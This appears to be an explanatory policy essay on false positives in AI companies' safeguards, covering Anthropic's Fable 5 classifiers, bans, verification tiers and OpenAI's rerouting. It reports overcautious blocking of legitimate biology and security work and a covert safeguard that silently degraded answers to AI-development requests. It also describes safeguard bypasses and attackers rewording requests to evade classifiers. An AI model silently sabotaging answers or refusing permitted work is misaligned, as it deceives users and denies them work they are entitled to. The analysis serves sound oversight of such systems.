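- It also blocks high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's system with permission to test it.
- It allows some lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but blocks a large fraction of it as part of the margin.
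- It means to allow ordinary work such as debugging and installing security patches, and considers most blocks there to be false positives.

The second group shows the limits of judging a request by its text alone, because a tester with a signed contract and a burglar can type the same words.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with nearly all biology questions blocked, because developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It adds that precision is difficult partly because scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

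At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists could still be interrupted far more often than that. If they account for one session in 50 and the classifiers interrupt all of their sessions, this adds only two percentage points to the average.

The fallbacks also interfered with independent testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model, and that the fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%.

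### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 openly switched models for biology and cybersecurity, but it restricted AI development work covertly. When the system detected cutting-edge work, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it made Fable's answers less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

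A researcher could have received a deliberately weakened answer and spent a week acting on it. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic apologised and announced within two days that it would make the safeguard visible. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

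That estimate may have been right, but users could not have helped to test it, because someone who doesn't know that a system has weakened her answer can't report the mistake. Anthropic would have had to find the system's errors itself by examining a sample of flagged requests.

### The suspension of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, inside or outside the country. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, and that the order covered Anthropic's own employees who weren't US citizens. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

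People made these decisions, but they had to make such a drastic one because they had no working access gate. The order allowed Americans to use the models, so every American who lost access was a false positive. A hasty check would have made other mistakes. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, so a filter based on it would have admitted a German in Chicago and excluded an American in Berlin. Even an identity document might not have established nationality, since a driving licence usually doesn't show it.

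The US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. After two weeks of testing, the company reported that less capable models could produce the same results. If so, the suspension prevented little harm. But Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a strong interest in getting access restored.

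There is a case for suspending first and investigating afterwards when officials fear a very large *M*. It depends on officials reviewing the suspension quickly and telling the company what it has to answer, just as a bank that freezes a transfer should soon have an employee look at it. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent and fair process. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, warning that companies would end up "competing for political favors".

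The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

If Anthropic was right that the bypass had unlocked "routine defensive cybersecurity work", blocking it prevented little harm and interrupted ordinary programmers more often. This trade is hard to justify by the formula alone, but the benefit was that the government let the model return.

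### What a fall in blocked requests shows

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85% in its tests. Staff had rewritten the rules that the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. People could now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, which was by then Opus 5.

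If the new classifier was right to allow those requests, at least 85% of the launch version's biology blocks in these tests were false positives. We would expect this from the threshold, which was based on the relative harm of each kind of error.

Whether the new classifier is better also depends on how many harmful requests still get through, because a company could get the same reduction in blocks by ignoring 85% of flags at random. Anthropic says it verified that the new version generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), but its announcement doesn't include a catch rate. If the rate fell from 99% to 97%, for example, the number of misses would triple.

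Safeguards can also interrupt users less often because the rules have changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its programming tool will see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software flaws, though not write programs that exploit them. Some requests that the old classifier correctly blocked under the old rules are now allowed. Anthropic still keeps a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5.

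### 11.4 million banned accounts

A banned user loses access to the whole service, whereas a user whose question is blocked can still ask another. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

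| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

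In the latest period, people appealed about as often as before but won three times as often. The obvious worry is that a larger share of the bans were wrong. Reviewers might also have become more lenient, or Anthropic might have corrected one large mistake that affected many accounts. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

The error rate can't be calculated from overturn rates alone, because those depend on who appeals. If everyone Anthropic wrongly banned had appealed and won, there would have been about 42,000 wrongful bans. If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate as appealed bans were overturned, there would have been about 1.2 million. Many banned accounts may have been fake, and their operators may seldom appeal, which would make the second estimate far too high. Anthropic says that groups trying to copy its models' abilities use thousands of fake accounts.

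The reversal rate is also uncertain because some appeals may still have been pending at the end of June. Anthropic tells banned users that replies are slower than normal. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still waiting, reviewers would have reversed 14% of the appeals they had decided, not 10.6%.

The totals also don't show how many bans were fully automated. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), specially prepared Claude models power its systems for detecting and acting on violations, but this doesn't establish whether an employee confirms each ban. If people had spent one minute reviewing each of the 11.4 million bans, the work would have taken about 210 full-time staff six months. Anthropic could afford that, although a minute might not be long enough to review a ban.

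Maynard describes the EU's reporting form, on which online platforms state how many of their actions were automated and how accurate the automated tools were. Anthropic files a report under the same law, but only for the parts of Claude.ai that the law covers. It could publish the same breakdown for all its bans, along with their causes. Its current figures don't distinguish an account opened in an unsupported country from one used to ask for help with a weapon.

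A user banned by Anthropic can log in to reach an appeal form and can usually export some of her data. On its help page, the company lists general reasons for bans, such as repeated violations of its usage policy, but doesn't promise to tell her which messages caused the ban. If they were about a poisoning in a novel she was writing, she would need to know that before she could explain them.

### Proving who you are

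Identity checks can reduce false positives because the same request carries a different risk depending on who sends it. In the invented example, ambiguous security requests had a 0.2% chance of harm. Suppose the chance is 0.01% when the sender has proved that they work in security. With a threshold of 0.1%, the company should block the request from the public and allow it from a verified professional.

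Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malware. It is the only tier open to individuals, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The second is for organisations that test systems by attacking them. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. The third covers systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

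Objective requirements make access decisions more consistent, but they can exclude competent people. To join the second tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with security certifications. Two excellent testers who started a firm six months ago would not qualify. They could still apply for the first tier, but it doesn't cover the work they do.

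Simple administrative rules can also cut off people who did nothing wrong. An organisation in the second tier may have up to 75 users, including administrators, in Anthropic's developer console. If someone adds a 76th, every team in the organisation loses the special access until it is back within the limit.

Anthropic's identity check, described in *Identity verification on Claude*, requires a physical government-issued identity document and sometimes a live selfie. It rejects photocopies and digital licences. Someone who fails because of a blurry photo can try several times and then contact the company.

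Checking a user's passport can confirm her identity but doesn't reveal what she intends to do. A verified employee might misuse the model, or a criminal might take over her account. Anthropic therefore monitors approved users and still forbids them from activities such as extortion. It can narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Approved users can also be blocked by mistake. In an e-mail to one approved organisation, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting such errors and said its team would review the specific block. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

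Scientists have a similar route. Anthropic runs a programme, developed with the US government, for life-science professionals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements, so a biologist working alone can't join. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

### OpenAI's rerouted requests

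In February 2026, OpenAI's monitors began redirecting suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described how people could verify their identity to continue higher-risk security work, and warned that the monitors might affect legitimate developers while the company adjusted them.

Some affected users did not know that their requests had been rerouted. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a message about rerouting at first, and other versions were to follow within days. In a forum post, *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user describes how the tool suddenly slowed down and seemed different on 12 February. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering.

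A bug had made the problem worse that month by wrongly flagging some users. OpenAI appears to have fixed the bug soon afterwards. The missing messages seem to have been a gap in the product rather than a policy like Anthropic's hidden safeguard, but a user without logs would have been just as confused.

Repeated flags could also make the system reroute everything a user sent, not just the flagged requests, until she joined the verified programme or the restriction expired (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). An innocent user might have had to hand over identity documents to undo the software's mistake. OpenAI said in its guidance that it planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests.

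Mistakes continued after February. By April, users had reported dozens of false positives. In July, a faulty update treated ordinary uploads of code to private storage as attempts to steal data, according to Vaughan (2026). OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

A business that builds products on OpenAI's models may also lose access because of one customer's requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that suspicious activity above certain thresholds can lead to a temporary loss of access, which may apply to the whole organisation if the business doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user. The service could then stop for every other customer. If the business does provide identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. People can ask support to lift the seven-day restriction early, but this helps only if support answers in time.

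OpenAI says in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wants to avoid "arbitrarily deciding" who gets access, and that it plans to use clear criteria such as identity checks and automate more of the process. Automation could help small applicants who would otherwise wait behind large customers. But choosing the criteria would become the main decision, and a mistake in the criteria would affect every applicant in the same position. For now, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a review in which approval isn't automatic.

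In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced two tiers, one for most defenders and another for approved users of specialised models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models had often refused requests from many defenders. Verification still doesn't remove every restriction, because the basic tier leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place, according to OpenAI.

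### The five failure conditions at both companies

Both companies do better at notifying people and correcting errors than the agencies behind MiDAS and Robodebt, but neither gives outsiders enough information to judge how often its automated access decisions are wrong.

| Failure condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures errors | Partly present. It measures false positives, but its August announcement gave a reduction, not a rate | Unclear. It expects its checks to affect only a small share of traffic |
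| Reviewers lack time, information or authority | Unclear. Replies to ban appeals are slow | Unclear. It promises human review before some restrictions |
| Affected people are not told or cannot answer | Partly present. Blocks are now visible, but people may not learn exactly what caused a block or ban | Partly present. Notices have improved since February, but an appeal may take longer than the restriction |
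| Corrected cases do not change the rule | Mostly absent. It has retrained its classifiers to reduce false positives | Mostly absent. It fixed the February bug and withdrew the July update |
| The operator gains from errors or does not bear their cost | Partly present | Partly present |

The notices are now fairly informative. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users of its apps see a message when a block switches models, and that a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until they switch back. Users may still struggle to find the cause, because the classifiers also read material they didn't type, such as files and search results, so a page they never opened could trigger the block.

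Ordinary users can send feedback about a mistaken block, and Anthropic says it uses these reports to improve the classifier. This may help future users, but it isn't an appeal and doesn't get Fable to answer the original request. For most single questions, feedback seems enough, because the harm from a mistaken block is too small to justify a human review. A professional who hits the same block every day needs more, such as the review Anthropic offers to verified organisations.

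Unlike Michigan's agency, a company loses money if frustrated customers move to a rival, so it has a financial incentive to reduce false positives. But it also has incentives to block too much. After the June suspension, Anthropic knew that it could lose every customer of its newest model for weeks because of one reported bypass, while a single unnecessary block costs it very little.

Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user pays for the question and for the text written so far. If it stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges only in a few categories, including biology, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. It says it makes these charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input, a user charged for a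 wrongly blocked question of 2,000 tokens pays about two cents for the company's mistake.

### How much secrecy does security require?

Companies have a good reason to keep some details of their safeguards secret. Suppose each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a classifier. An attacker who can see every block could keep trying, and would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. A precise explanation of each block would help him succeed sooner by showing him what to change. If the system instead gave him a weakened answer without telling him, he might not realise he had failed.

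This is the best argument for Anthropic's hidden safeguard, but the company undermined it by disclosing the safeguard in its 319-page system card. A determined attacker could have read about the safeguard there and compared Fable's answers with another model's. Honest users who hadn't read the card were the most likely to be misled.

A company can make probing harder without misleading anyone. It can limit how many blocked requests an account may send, or have an employee review accounts that keep rewording the same dangerous request. These measures will catch some security researchers too, so there must be a way to appeal.

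The compromise that suits benefit fraud detection also suits systems that control access to AI models. A company can tell users that it blocked a request, which broad category the request fell into, which model answered and how to report a mistake. It can keep the exact thresholds and trigger phrases secret from users but share them with the employees who review appeals. A banned user needs more detail than someone who had one question blocked, because she has more to lose.

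Sometimes even the existence of a restriction might have to stay secret for a while, for example if a notice would warn someone the police are investigating for planning an attack. An employee should approve that exception for a particular person and set a date to reconsider it. A vaccine researcher whose question only resembled a dangerous one would still be told that Fable hadn't answered it, and could apply for verified access or ask a colleague.
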